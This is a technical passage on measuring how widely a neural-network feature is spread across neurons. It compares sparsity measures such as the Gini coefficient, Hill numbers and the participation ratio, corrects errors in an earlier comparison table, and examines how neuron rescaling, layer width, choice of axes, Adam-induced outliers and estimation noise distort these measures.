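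The second proof derives Babies from Robin Hood, Scaling and Cloning. It starts with N + 1 copies of a vector with N entries and divides each entry of one copy equally among the corresponding entries of the others. This raises sparsity and leaves N enlarged copies and N zeros. After rescaling, the result is N copies of the original vector, each with one zero added. By Cloning, adding a zero therefore makes the original vector sparser.

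Rising Tide also follows from Robin Hood and Scaling. Adding 0.5 to each entry of [1, 3, 5] and rescaling the result to the old total of 9 gives [1.29, 3, 4.71]. Moving 0.29 from the largest entry to the smallest gives the same vector. For any vector, adding a positive constant to every entry and rescaling to the old total moves each entry the same fraction of the way towards the mean. Transfers from entries above the mean to entries below it can produce this change without reversing the order of any two entries. This leaves only Robin Hood, Scaling and Cloning as separate requirements.

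### Errors in the comparison

This last connection shows a mistake in the 2008 table. Hurley and Rickard list the l2 norm divided by the l1 norm as satisfying Robin Hood and Scaling but failing Rising Tide. This is impossible, because any measure that satisfies the first two must also satisfy the third. On their test vectors, the ratio falls from 0.657 for [1, 3, 5] to 0.637 for [1.5, 3.5, 5.5], as Rising Tide requires.

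The error is in the algebra of their proof. Write s₁ for the sum of the entries, s₂ for the sum of their squares and α for the added amount. The ratio falls if

2s₁(s₁² − N s₂) < αN(N s₂ − s₁²)

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, N s₂ is larger than s₁² unless all the entries are equal. The left side is then negative and the right side positive, so the condition holds for every positive α. The published proof mistakenly has N s₁² − s₂ instead of N s₂ − s₁², and so reaches the opposite conclusion. The proof for the Hoyer measure a few pages later uses the correct inequality. At a fixed N, the Hoyer measure rises and falls with the same ratio, so both measures must give the same result on Rising Tide.

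The row for Shannon entropy has other problems. The table defines this measure as −Σ c̃ log c̃², where the c̃ are energy shares, and reports that it fails every criterion. But energy shares don't change when all entries double, so the measure must satisfy Scaling. It equals 1.38 for both vectors in the supposed counterexample, [0, 1, 3, 5] and [0, 2, 6, 10]. (A second entropy measure in the table uses the raw entries and does fail.) The sign is also wrong, because Hurley and Rickard meant all fifteen measures to rise with sparsity, but entropy falls as a vector becomes sparser. When they increased the proportion of zeros in a vector of zeros and ones, this entropy was the only measure that didn't rise.

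Two of the printed test pairs are also wrong. The inequality in the desired outcome for Rising Tide is reversed. The pair for Cloning compares [0, 1, 3, 5] with [0, 0, 1, 1, 3, 5], which is not a true copy because 3 and 5 appear only once. The Gini coefficient is 0.472 for the first vector and 0.567 for the second, so it would fail this test. For the true clone, [0, 0, 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, 5], it is 0.472. The proof that the Gini coefficient satisfies Cloning is sound and doesn't depend on this example.

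None of these mistakes removes the Gini coefficient from first place, but it had to share that place a year later. In the journal version of the paper, Hurley and Rickard (2009) name two measures that meet all six criteria: the Gini coefficient and the pq-mean with p ≤ 1 and q > 1. The pq-mean compares two averages of the entries:

−(Σ|vᵢ|ᵖ / N)^(1/p) / (Σ|vᵢ|^q / N)^(1/q)

For p = 1 and q = 2, it equals −√(D₂/N). At a fixed N, it increases with the ratio of the l2 norm to the l1 norm, so the 2009 result also implies that this ratio satisfies Rising Tide.

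### Other measures that meet all six

The Gini coefficient stood out because of which fifteen candidates were compared, and other measures also satisfy all six criteria. Cloning a vector doubles both its effective number and N, so the effective number divided by N satisfies Cloning. If the effective number also responds correctly to Robin Hood and Scaling, the other three criteria follow. Hill numbers of orders 1 and 2, computed from amplitude shares, therefore yield measures that satisfy all six, such as 1 − D₂/N. *A Generalised Differential Framework for Measuring Signal Sparsity* (Maronidis, Chatzilari and colleagues, 2016) constructs another family of measures that all satisfy the criteria, including the Gini coefficient.

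Mechanical engineering researchers already use the order-1 version to look for early signs of wear in the vibrations of bearings. Their "negative entropy" is ln N − H, or −ln(D₁/N). According to Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Research on Sparsity Measures for Rotating Machinery Health Monitoring*, it satisfies every criterion except Bill Gates. They note that, with two entries, the measure's derivative with respect to one of them can be negative. However, this happens only while that entry is the smaller of the two. The Bill Gates criterion applies only once the growing entry is large enough, so negative entropy meets all six criteria.

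For order 2, Diao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Pruning Deep Neural Networks from a Sparsity Perspective*, use what they call the PQ Index, which is 1 plus the pq-mean. They use it to decide how many weights they can remove from a network. If one keeps the r largest weights, and the discarded weights have a total size of at most η times that of the kept ones, then for p = 1 and q = 2 their bound reduces to

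r ≥ D₂ / (1 + η)²

In the standard example, keeping the three largest entries retains 0.8 of the amplitude and discards 0.2, so η is 0.25 and the bound is 2.46. Diao and colleagues report that setting η to 0 was safe in their experiments, which makes the bound equal to D₂. The effective number therefore has a practical meaning that is hard to see from the index between 0 and 1.

Two measures can meet the same criteria and still disagree. *Toward Unifying Group Fairness Evaluation from a Sparsity Perspective* (2025) states as a theorem that the PQ Index with p = 1 and q = 2 never exceeds the Gini coefficient. This holds for the standard example, where the PQ Index is 0.12 and the Gini coefficient is 0.28, but not in general. For a vector with one entry of 10 and a hundred entries of 1, the PQ Index is 0.23 and the Gini coefficient is only 0.08. The single large entry raises the PQ Index sharply,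 but the Gini coefficient stays low because the other hundred entries are equal.

### Why a count should fail Cloning

Hurley and Rickard call the Cloning criterion controversial, but defend it by arguing that a sparsity measure should converge to a fixed value as more entries are drawn from the same distribution. In their test with entries from a Poisson distribution with mean 5, only the Gini coefficient, the Hoyer measure and the inverse participation ratio converged.

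The Cloning criterion, which requires a measure to stay the same when every value is duplicated, is reasonable for a measure of inequality but not for an effective number. An effective number counts neurons, so by the replication principle it should double when a second set of neurons carries an identical copy of the feature. The Babies criterion, which requires sparsity to increase when zeros are added, is unsuitable for the same reason, since a neuron that plays no part in a feature should not affect the count of neurons that do.

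The inverse participation ratio in the Poisson test illustrates the difference. For these entries the participation ratio is about 0.58 N, where N is the number of entries, so its inverse is about 1.7/N and converges to zero. Any other distribution with a finite fourth moment would give the same limit, so the limit can't be used to tell how sparse the entries are. Dividing the participation ratio by N would give an informative value, 0.58.

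Hurley and Rickard also criticized the same measure because, in their test with zeros and ones, it hardly rose until the vector was already very sparse. This too results from taking the reciprocal. For a vector with K ones and zeros elsewhere, the inverse participation ratio is 1/K. If the vector has 1,000 entries, the ratio rises from 0.001 to 0.002 as K falls from 1,000 to 500, and from 0.5 to 1 as K falls from 2 to 1. The participation ratio is K, so it falls steadily as ones are replaced by zeros.

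Goswami and colleagues had the opposite problem, because the Gini coefficient missed the sparsity they wanted to measure. They applied it to the number of connections each node has in a network of people or other nodes. A ring of 1,000 nodes, each connected to its two neighbours, has a Gini coefficient of 0 because all nodes have the same number of connections. Yet the ring is extremely sparse in the usual sense, with only 2,000 of a possible 999,000 connection ends. They therefore replaced the actual total of connection ends in the formula with the possible total, which raises the score to 0.998.

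A paper that reports only a Gini coefficient also has to state the layer's width, because a coefficient of 0.99 corresponds to about 5 equally loaded neurons in a layer of 512 and about 41 in a layer of 4,096. In a wide layer, most features also have coefficients in a narrow band near 1. With 800 neurons, features on 1, 8 and 40 equally loaded neurons have coefficients of 0.999, 0.99 and 0.95, so a 40-fold difference in the count changes the coefficient by only about 0.05.

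### Moving amplitude or moving energy

The participation ratio fails the Robin Hood criterion in the 2008 table, where its inverse is listed as κ₄. The counterexample is correct, since moving 0.01 from the second entry of [0.3, 1, 2] to the first gives [0.31, 0.99, 2] and raises the inverse participation ratio from 0.6565 to 0.6586, when it should fall.

The transfer keeps the sum of the entries constant but not the sum of their squares. The combined energy of the first two entries falls from 1.09 to 1.076. The third entry is unchanged, but its share of the energy rises from 0.786 to 0.788, which outweighs the more even split between the other two. Transferring energy instead avoids this problem. Moving 0.1 of energy from the second entry to the first changes the squares from (0.09, 1, 4) to (0.19, 0.9, 4), and the inverse participation ratio falls to 0.6502. The ratio always falls in this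 case because moving part of a larger share to a smaller one reduces the sum of squared shares.

Every common energy-based measure has the same weakness, which is that it can fall when a feature spreads to another neuron. For example, moving 0.8 from the second entry of (10, 2, 0) to the third gives (10, 1.2, 0.8). This lowers the energy-based Hill number of order 1 from 1.18 to 1.12 and that of order 2 from 1.08 to 1.04, while the amplitude-based Hill number of order 2 rises from 1.38 to 1.41.

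The dividing line is at order ½. Written in terms of the entries, the energy-based Hill number of an order q below 1 is

(Σ|vᵢ|^(2q))^(1/(1−q)) / (Σvᵢ²)^(q/(1−q))

A Robin Hood transfer of amplitude always lowers the denominator of the energy-based Hill number. When the order q is at most ½, the transfer doesn't lower the numerator, so the count rises. Above order ½, a transfer between two small entries beside a much larger one can lower the count. At exactly ½, the formula becomes (Σ|vᵢ|)²/Σvᵢ², which is also the amplitude-based Hill number of order 2. Changing from amplitude to energy at order 2 therefore has the same effect as raising the order of an energy-based measure from ½ to 2.

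Hurley and Rickard describe a sparse vector as one in which a few entries hold most of the energy, but their Robin Hood test moves amplitude instead. A decoder column has length 1 by construction, and only transfers of energy preserve that length, so failing the test is not a good reason to avoid the participation ratio there. For a mean-difference vector, whose entries are changes in activation, an amplitude transfer is at least as natural as an energy transfer, and researchers who want a measure that responds correctly to amplitude transfers should use amplitude shares.

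The table applies the six criteria to the measures compared so far, with the corrections above. "Yes" means that the measure moves toward less or more sparsity, as the criterion requires. For a count, less sparsity means a higher value.

| Measure | Robin Hood | Scaling | Rising Tide | Cloning | Bill Gates | Babies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 0, number of non-zero entries | no | yes | no | doubles | no | unchanged |
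| Orders 1 and 2, amplitude shares | yes | yes | yes | doubles | yes | unchanged |
| Orders 1 and 2, energy shares (including the participation ratio) | only for energy | yes | yes | doubles | yes | unchanged |
| Infinite order, amplitude shares | only if the largest entry gives | yes | yes | doubles | yes | unchanged |
| Gini count, N(1 − G) | yes | yes | yes | doubles | yes | unchanged |
| l2 norm divided by l1 norm | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
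| Hoyer measure | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Gini coefficient | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 1 − D/N, with D of order 1 or 2 from amplitude shares | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The Hoyer measure satisfies Babies except when a vector has a single non-zero entry. Such a vector already scores the maximum of 1, so adding another zero cannot raise its score. The criteria rule out order 0 and cast doubt on infinite order, which ignores transfers between smaller entries. They do not distinguish the Gini count from the amplitude-based Hill numbers of orders 1 and 2. All three have identical rows in the table, even though their values can differ by a factor of more than ten.

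## How scale, layer width and choice of axes distort the measures

The criteria for sparsity measures apply to a vector whose entries are already fixed, but in a neural network those entries depend partly on arbitrary choices, such as the units of each neuron's activation and the axes that describe the layer. Changing these can reduce a feature's effective number from 4 to almost 1 without changing the function the network computes. Researchers use "scale" to mean three different things: the size of the whole feature vector, the size of one neuron's activations and the width of the layer.

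### Multiplying the whole vector

Doubling every entry of the standard example (4, 2, 2, 1, 1) leaves the shares unchanged, so the Hill numbers, the Gini coefficient and the Hoyer measure do not change either. This property is the Scaling criterion. But the sum of the entries rises from 10 to 20, and the vector's Euclidean length rises from 5.1 to 10.2. The number of neurons that reach a threshold can also change. With a threshold of 2, it rises from three to five.

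Fixing the vector's length at 1, as is usual for decoder columns, stops rescaling from changing a threshold count, but the count can still miss the most widely spread features. If a feature is spread equally over m neurons, each entry has magnitude 1/√m. Counting the entries with magnitude at least 0.1 therefore gives 100 for a feature on 100 neurons and zero for a feature on 101.

### Rescaling a single neuron

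For any positive c, ReLU(cz) = c × ReLU(z). Multiplying a ReLU neuron's input weights and bias by 10 therefore makes its activation ten times as large. If its output weights are also divided by 10, the next layer receives the same numbers as before, and the network computes the same function.

The feature vector does change. Suppose that four neurons carry a feature equally, with entries (1, 1, 1, 1), and that one of them undergoes this rescaling. The entries become (10, 1, 1, 1), and the order-2 Hill numbers are

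- for amplitude shares, 13²/103 = 1.64
- for energy shares, 103²/10,003 = 1.06

At order 1 the values are 2.21 and 1.18, and the Gini count is 1.92. All of these were 4 before the rescaling.

Rescaling can also make a feature look more widely spread. Dividing the activations of the first three neurons in the standard example by 4, 2 and 2 turns the vector into (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), with an effective number of 5 by every measure. For a single feature, a suitable choice of units can thus give any value above 1 and up to the number of neurons with non-zero entries. Only the order-0 count is immune. (The same units apply to every feature in the layer, so one cannot choose them separately for each feature.)

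Many current language models don't use ReLU, but they have the same freedom in a different place. Arora and colleagues give the formula for the gated MLP, in which each neuron's activation is the product of two numbers:

hᵢ = SiLU(gᵢ) × uᵢ

Both gᵢ and uᵢ are weighted sums of the layer's inputs, and SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. Multiplying the weights behind uᵢ by 10 and dividing the neuron's output weights by 10 leaves the layer's output unchanged. The same is true for −10, so both the scale and the sign of the neuron's activation are arbitrary. In an MLP without a gate, a smooth function such as GELU prevents this exact rescaling, because GELU(10z) is not 10 × GELU(z).

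Neurons can differ greatly in scale in practice. *SmoothRot* (2025), a method for storing language models in 4-bit numbers, targets MLP activations that often exceed 1,000 in size. It brings them below 0.5 by combining a rotation with a separate scaling factor for each neuron. A neuron with activations in the thousands can dominate the energy shares of any feature that affects it.

### Weighting by the output weights

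The remedy is to multiply each entry by the length of that neuron's vector of output weights:

v′ᵢ = |vᵢ| × ‖oᵢ‖

where oᵢ lists the weights with which neuron i feeds the next layer. Rescaling multiplies vᵢ by 10 and divides ‖oᵢ‖ by 10, so the product stays the same. If the four neurons in the example originally had output weights of length 1, the weighted entries are (1, 1, 1, 1) both before and after the rescaling. The weighted entry is the distance by which neuron i moves the layer's output when the feature's strength rises by one unit.

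This remedy can fail in a stack of ReLU layers, because the neurons of the next layer have arbitrary units too. Suppose neuron A feeds only neuron P in the next layer, and neuron B feeds only neuron Q. Multiplying P's input weights by 10 and dividing its output weights by 10 leaves the function unchanged but makes A's output weight ten times as large. If A and B had equal weighted entries before this change, their amplitude-based order-2 count falls from 2 to 1.20.

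Transformers largely avoid this difficulty because the MLP's output goes into the residual stream, a running sum to which every layer adds its output. The main freedom in choosing units there is to rotate all the coordinates together, which doesn't change the length of any vector. Rotation would change the sum of the absolute output weights, so the length is the right choice.

Another weakness is that the length of oᵢ does not reflect its direction. Two neurons with equal entries and opposite output weights cancel completely but still count as two. A neuron may also write strongly in a direction that has no effect on later layers.

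Removing a neuron has the same effect whatever its scale, so ablation effects don't depend on the units. Neither do the attribution scores that Arora and colleagues use to find circuits. Each score is a shift in activation times the output's sensitivity to that activation. Rescaling the activation by 10 multiplies the shift by 10 and divides the sensitivity by 10, so the score stays the same. The disadvantage is that such scores describe the effect on one chosen output, so the same feature can have a different spread for each output.

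Another option is to divide each entry by the standard deviation of that neuron's activation over a dataset. This also cancels the units, but it measures the feature's effect relative to how much the neuron varies overall. A neuron that varies very little can then get a large share even if it has almost no influence on the next layer.

### Comparing layers of different widths

Whether a feature's measured spread should change when a layer is widened depends on the question being asked. The table compares a feature on 8 equally loaded neurons in a layer of 800 with two features in layers of 8,000, one on 8 neurons and the other on 80.

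| Measure | 8 of 800 | 8 of 8,000 | 80 of 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number D | 8 | 8 | 80 |
| Fraction, D/N | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.99 |
| Logarithmic, 1 − ln D / ln N | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.51 |

Across layers of different widths, the effective number D stays the same if the feature occupies the same number of neurons, while the fraction and the Gini coefficient stay the same if it occupies the same share of the layer. The logarithmic score instead stays the same if D grows as a fixed power of the layer width N, so a feature that occupies 8 of 800 neurons has the same score, 0.69, as one that occupies about 16 of 8,000.

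Fernández and colleagues based the metrics they introduced in October 2026 on the logarithmic version. They wanted to compare networks of different widths and objected that the maximum of the participation ratio depends on the architecture. Their ratio of norms can reach √N for N numbers. Two equal non-zero values, with any others zero, give √2 whether there are 2 numbers or 16, although the first case is as spread out as possible and the second is highly concentrated.

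Their solution starts with the Rényi divergence, a measure of how far a list of shares is from another list. When the other list consists of N equal shares, the divergence of order q is ln N − ln D_q. Dividing by its largest possible value, ln N, gives

C_q = 1 − ln D_q / ln N

This measure is 0 when all shares are equal and 1 when a single entry holds the whole total, regardless of N. D_q never increases with q, so the measure never decreases. At order 2, the two lists in the example score 0 and 0.75.

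Fernández and colleagues applied the metrics to a hidden layer's Jacobian, a table of how fast each neuron's activation changes with each input variable. They calculated the shares from the magnitudes of the table's minors, which are the determinants of its square sub-tables. The 1×1 minors are the table's entries, and larger minors describe how groups of neurons respond jointly to groups of inputs. Interest in the minors comes from a theorem by Kolmogorov and Arnold about building any continuous function out of functions of one variable. Many rows of the Jacobian are zero in the theorem's construction, and Freedman and Mulligan had asked whether ordinary networks develop a similar pattern.

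The experiment trained networks with one hidden layer of 8 or 32 neurons to compute sin(πx₁) sin(πx₂) sin(πx₃), a continuous version of the XOR problem. There were four training runs for each width. After 500 passes through the data, the narrow networks explained 60 percent of the variance in new examples on average, and the wide ones explained 93 percent. Concentration rose at both widths and for every order tested:

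| | Number of minors | C₂ before training | C₂ after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 neurons, minors of size 1 | 24 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| 8 neurons, minors of size 3 | 56 | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| 32 neurons, minors of size 1 | 96 | 0.11 | 0.38 |
| 32 neurons, minors of size 3 | 4,960 | 0.12 | 0.64 |

For the minors of size 3 in the wide networks, C₂ had passed 0.2 by epoch 19, when the predictions were still no better than a constant. It peaked at 0.66 around epoch 238, then fell slightly while accuracy kept improving. At about the same time as this peak, the number of neurons with near-zero input weights reached its maximum, an average of 13 out of 32. Concentration and performance are therefore related during only part of training.

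The normalisation gives 0 and 1 the same meaning at every layer width, but values in between are not directly comparable across widths. Before training, squaring the average participation ratios gives effective numbers of about 13 out of 24 for the narrow networks and 58 out of 96 for the wide ones. These fractions, 0.55 and 0.60, are almost the same, yet C₂ for minors of size 1 is 0.19 for the narrow networks and 0.11 for the wide ones. Much of that difference comes from dividing by ln N, which is 3.2 for the narrow networks and 4.6 for the wide ones. After training, the fractions are 0.40 and 0.18, so the finding that the wide networks became more concentrated does not depend on the normalisation.

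### What a random direction scores

The two fractions for untrained networks are close to 0.64, the value for a random direction. A random direction is a better reference point than one whose entries are all equal, because even a feature unrelated to individual neurons will have unequal entries.

As the entries of a random direction are approximately Gaussian, one can calculate its score for each measure. The amplitude-based value of order 2 is the simplest. For a standard Gaussian number z, the average of z² is 1 and the average absolute value is

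2 ∫₀^∞ z e^(−z²/2) / √(2π) dz = 2/√(2π) = √(2/π)

In a wide layer, Σ|vᵢ| is then close to N√(2/π) and Σvᵢ² is close to N, so

D₂ = (Σ|vᵢ|)² / Σvᵢ² ≈ N² × (2/π) / N = 2N/π ≈ 0.64 N

The other values come from similar averages:

| Measure | Random direction, wide layer | In a layer of 512 |
|---|---|---|
| Order 2, energy shares (participation ratio) | 0.33 N | 171 |
| Order 1, energy shares | 0.48 N | 247 |
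| Order 2, amplitude shares | 0.64 N | 326 |
| Order 1, amplitude shares | 0.75 N | 386 |
| Gini count, amplitude shares | 0.59 N | 300 |
| Gini coefficient, amplitude shares | 0.41 | 0.41 |

The constants are 1/3, about 0.482, 2/π, about 0.753, 2 − √2 and √2 − 1. The effective number of infinite order has no such constant, because the largest of N Gaussian numbers grows slowly with N.

The table helps in comparing papers that use different measures. In a layer of 512 neurons, an effective number of 171 is what a random direction would give if the measure is the participation ratio. If the measure is the amplitude-based value of order 1, the same number means that the feature is less than half as spread out as a random direction. Dividing the measured value by the random value for the same measure and width gives 1 for a feature with no preference for particular neurons. The ratio can exceed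 1, since perfectly equal entries give 3 for the participation ratio and 1.33 for the amplitude-based value of order 1.

A random direction's score still depends on layer width after logarithmic normalisation. Its amplitude-based C₂ is about 0.45/ln N, which is 0.14 for 24 entries, 0.10 for 96 and 0.05 for 8,000. A wider layer would therefore seem less concentrated even if all its features were random directions.

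### Why the axes matter

Rotation leaves the spectral measures unchanged, but the spread of a feature vector depends on the choice of axes. A suitable rotation turns the standard example into (5.1, 0, 0, 0, 0), which lowers its participation ratio from 2.33 to 1. For a quantum state of ten spins that all point up, the effective number of basis states is 1 in the up/down basis and 1,024 in the left/right basis. Lindner and colleagues choose their coordinate systems based on the physics of each phase of matter. Using the neuron basis to measure spread in a network requires a comparable justification.

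After an elementwise nonlinear function, there is a reason to prefer the neuron axes over rotated ones. ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the vector is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The surrounding weights therefore cannot compensate for a rotation of the layer. They can compensate for reordering the neurons, which doesn't change any effective number, and for rescaling single neurons.

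A privileged basis makes features more likely to align with neurons but does not guarantee it. Experiments by Arora and colleagues suggest that some alignment occurs. They attribute the hundredfold difference in size between circuits of MLP activations and circuits of MLP outputs to the elementwise function, and found roughly the same factor in Gemma 2 2B. This explanation is plausible but remains a hypothesis, because the two kinds of circuit also differ in other ways. For example, the most important MLP outputs were concentrated in the last two layers, while the important activations came from many layers.

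Comparisons between networks also suggest that neuron axes matter. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) describes a test that matches the neurons of one network with those of another and gradually rotates one network's axes. The test indicated that the axes are not arbitrary, since rotating arbitrary axes should not affect the match. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) offers the theoretical explanation that a task's constraints lead different networks to the same axes.

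### The residual stream

A transformer's residual stream has no elementwise function of this kind, so one can change its axes as one can with word embeddings. To rotate the whole stream, one rotates the output of every matrix that writes to it and undoes the rotation in every matrix that reads from it. The normalisation step RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, doesn't interfere because rotation preserves length, as *ARO* (2026) points out. Real models usually also multiply each coordinate by a learned gain, but *PrismQuant* (2026) explains that one can first fold these gains into the weights that read from the stream.

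Rotating a finished model's residual stream can change a feature's participation ratio without changing the model's outputs. In a residual stream of 1,280 dimensions, a random rotation would typically raise a feature's ratio from 5 to about 427.

If the axes were arbitrary, every feature should look like a random direction. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tested this in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, after Tim Dettmers reported that some coordinates in large transformers reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. In a typical layer of their 200-million-parameter model, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 residual-stream coordinates sometimes exceeded 6 in absolute value.

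To avoid choosing a threshold, they also calculated the kurtosis of each token's activation vector. A sum of random directions has approximately Gaussian entries, so the kurtosis should be 3. The measured values were far higher, but after a random rotation they were almost exactly 3. (A kurtosis of 3 would not have proved that the axes were arbitrary, because features with Gaussian strengths could produce it too.)

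Elhage and colleagues then looked for the cause of the heavy tails. Replacing the usual normalisation with a version that treats all directions alike did not remove them. Rotating all the weights of the finished model hardly changed its loss, which suggests that limited numerical precision was not responsible either. They next trained models with fixed rotations between the residual stream and the layers. When all the layers shared one rotation, the residual stream had a kurtosis of 3, but the heavy tails appeared in the rotated coordinates the layers used. When each read and write had its own rotation, the tails almost disappeared. Both models performed as well as the original, so the privileged axes seemed to be a side effect of training.

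The remaining possible cause was Adam, the most widely used training algorithm. Adam adjusts each weight's step size according to that weight's past gradients, so its updates depend on the axes. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) steps in proportion to the gradient and has no preferred axes.

In *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus trained the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories with Adam and with SGD. The excess kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with SGD, which needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. By the kurtosis identity, an excess of 100 corresponds to a participation ratio of N/103 for the activation vector, compared with N/3 for a random one.

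Later work supports this explanation at larger scales and shows that the effect is avoidable. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) introduced OrthoAdam, which calculates Adam's running averages in rotated coordinates, and found that it practically eliminated the outliers. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) found that lowering the learning rate also reduces them, as does increasing the small constant that Adam adds to the denominator of its updates.

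Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. Its excess kurtosis was 0.04, compared with the 1,818.56 they report for standard models. They replaced the training algorithm Adam with Muon, but also changed the normalisation and the embeddings, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of Muon.

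Changing the algorithm only for fine-tuning has a much weaker effect, probably because the original training has already established the outliers. In *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026), models fine-tuned with Muon had lower activation kurtosis than those fine-tuned with Adam on four of eight benchmarks, slightly higher kurtosis on two and about the same on the other two.

Most trained models thus have privileged axes in the residual stream, but a feature's spread across them is still not easy to interpret, because outlier coordinates can distort it in the same way as a rescaled neuron. Suppose that a feature vector has 1,279 Gaussian entries with a standard deviation of 1, and one entry of 20 on an outlier coordinate. The outlier lowers the participation ratio from about 427 to 17, but it lowers the amplitude-based value of order 2 only from about 815 to 645. A researcher who saw only the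 participation ratio might conclude that the model stores the feature in a small group of coordinates, even though 76 percent of the feature's energy is spread at random over all the coordinates other than the outlier.

The axes may not be comparable between models either. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that transformers with the same architecture but different random starting points compute the same function up to a rotation of the residual stream. Such a rotation can change a feature's effective number even if the feature plays the same role in both models.

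For these reasons, MLP activations are safer for measuring spread over neurons. In the residual stream, a researcher can use a random rotation as a control. If the participation ratio is near N/3 both before and after the rotation, there is no sign that the feature is aligned with the axes. If it is much lower before the rotation, the next step is to remove the few outlier coordinates and recalculate the ratio. In the example above, the ratio would return to about 426, which would show that a single coordinate had caused the apparent concentration.

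## How noise and small samples distort the measures

Researchers have to estimate a feature vector from data, and estimation error leaves small non-zero entries, called the noise floor, on neurons that do not carry the feature. In a layer of several thousand neurons, these entries can add up to far more amplitude than the feature itself.

### One neuron among 3,072

Suppose a layer has 3,072 neurons, the MLP width in the smallest GPT-2 model, and only one of them carries a feature. That neuron's entry is 1 and all the others are 0, so the true count is 1 by every measure. Estimation adds an independent Gaussian error to every entry, with a standard deviation σ of 0.01, or 1 percent of the signal.

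Most of the measures need only three sums. A Gaussian error has an average size of σ√(2/π), an average square of σ² and an average fourth power of 3σ⁴. Ignoring the small error on the neuron that carries the feature,

Σ|vᵢ| ≈ 1 + 3,071 × 0.00798 = 25.50

Σvᵢ² ≈ 1 + 3,071 × 0.0001 = 1.307

Σvᵢ⁴ ≈ 1 + 3,071 × 0.00000003 = 1.0001

The order-2 value is then 25.50²/1.307 = 498 for amplitude shares and 1.307²/1.0001 = 1.7 for energy shares.

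For order 1, let xᵢ be either |vᵢ| or vᵢ², and let S be the sum of the xᵢ. The entropy of the shares xᵢ/S is

H = ln S − (Σ xᵢ ln xᵢ) / S

The neuron with the feature adds nothing to the sum on the right, because ln 1 = 0. For a standard Gaussian z, the average of |z| ln|z| is 0.046 and the average of z² ln z² is 0.730. With σ = 0.01, the noise entries contribute −111.4 to the sum for amplitudes and −2.604 for energies. The entropies are then 7.608 for amplitudes and 2.260 for energies, and their exponentials are about 2,010 and 9.6.

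The Gini coefficient of the noise entries alone is √2 − 1 for amplitudes and 2/π for energies, giving Gini counts of 1,799 and 1,116. Adding one entry larger than all the noise entries changes the count from C to w(C + 1) + 1, where w is the noise's share of the new total. This share is 0.961 for amplitudes and 0.235 for energies.

| Measure | True value | From amplitude shares | From energy shares |
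|---|---|---|---|
| Order 0 | 1 | 3,072 | 3,072 |
| Order 1 | 1 | 2,010 | 9.6 |
| Order 2 | 1 | 498 | 1.7 |
| Infinite order | 1 | 25.5 | 1.3 |
| Gini count | 1 | 1,730 | 263 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.9997 | 0.44 | 0.91 |

Squaring the entries reduces the influence of noise because a typical error has a hundredth of the signal's amplitude but only a ten-thousandth of its energy. Noise makes up 96 percent of the total amplitude and 23 percent of the total energy.

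A higher order reduces the effect of noise by giving small shares less weight, but the noise remains in the total used to calculate the shares. As a result, the neuron with the feature has an amplitude share of only 1/25.5. At infinite order, the measure depends only on this largest share and equals 25.5, which is the lowest amplitude-based value any order can give.

The size of the error matters as much as the choice of measure. Noise accounts for half of the total amplitude once σ reaches about 0.04 percent of the signal, but for half of the energy only at about 1.8 percent. For a single neuron with small errors, the participation ratio is roughly (1 + Nσ²)², where N is the number of neurons in the layer and σ is expressed as a fraction of the signal. The ratio rises to 14 with errors of 3 percent, and the full formula gives 523 with errors of 10 percent. The ratio also rises with the width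 of the layer. With 12,288 neurons, errors of 1 percent give a ratio of 5.0 for the same single neuron.

Counting only the entries above a cutoff removes much of the noise, but Hurley and Rickard point out that the choice of cutoff is then crucial. In the example, the average count is about 141 with a cutoff of two standard errors, 9 with three and 1.2 with four.

### The cost of ignoring small entries

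A measure that suppresses noise also suppresses neurons that carry the feature weakly. Suppose one neuron has an entry of 1 and 300 others have genuine entries of 0.05. Those 300 neurons hold 94 percent of the amplitude and 43 percent of the energy. The participation ratio is 3.1, compared with 23 for the energy-based value of order 1 and 146 for the amplitude-based value of order 2.

The weak neurons could easily matter more than the strong one. If the next layer adds up all 301 activations, weighting each by +1 or −1 to match the sign of its entry, the weak neurons contribute 15 to the sum and the strong neuron 1. Errors have random signs, so they would mostly cancel in such a sum. The 3,071 errors in the first example would typically add up to about 0.55.

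Repeating the estimate on new data can distinguish a real tail of small entries from a noise floor of the same size, because real entries keep their sign and approximate size across estimates, while errors do not. No formula applied to a single estimated vector can make this distinction.

### How large the errors are in practice

For a mean-difference vector, the standard error of an entry is

s √(1/n₊ + 1/n₋)

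where s is the standard deviation of the neuron's activation within each group, and n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of inputs with and without the feature. If s is as large as the shift that the feature causes in its one neuron, an error of 1 percent requires 20,000 inputs of each kind. With 200 of each kind the error is 10 percent. If the other neurons vary as much, the participation ratio is then 523 instead of 1.

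Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, studied these errors for vectors that separate examples of a concept from randomly chosen inputs. They proved that, under mild conditions, the errors become Gaussian as the number of random inputs grows, and their variance falls in inverse proportion to that number. The result covers linear classifiers as well as the mean difference. In the image network ResNet-50, the variance of the vectors for "striped", "zigzagged" and "dotted" followed this pattern.

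However, their analysis treats the concept examples as fixed, even though these are usually scarcer than the random inputs. Wenkmann and Garreau mention that a concept in the widely used Broden dataset has 50 examples on average. With 50 examples, the standard error of the concept's average activation is 0.14 times the standard deviation across examples, and adding random inputs does not reduce it.

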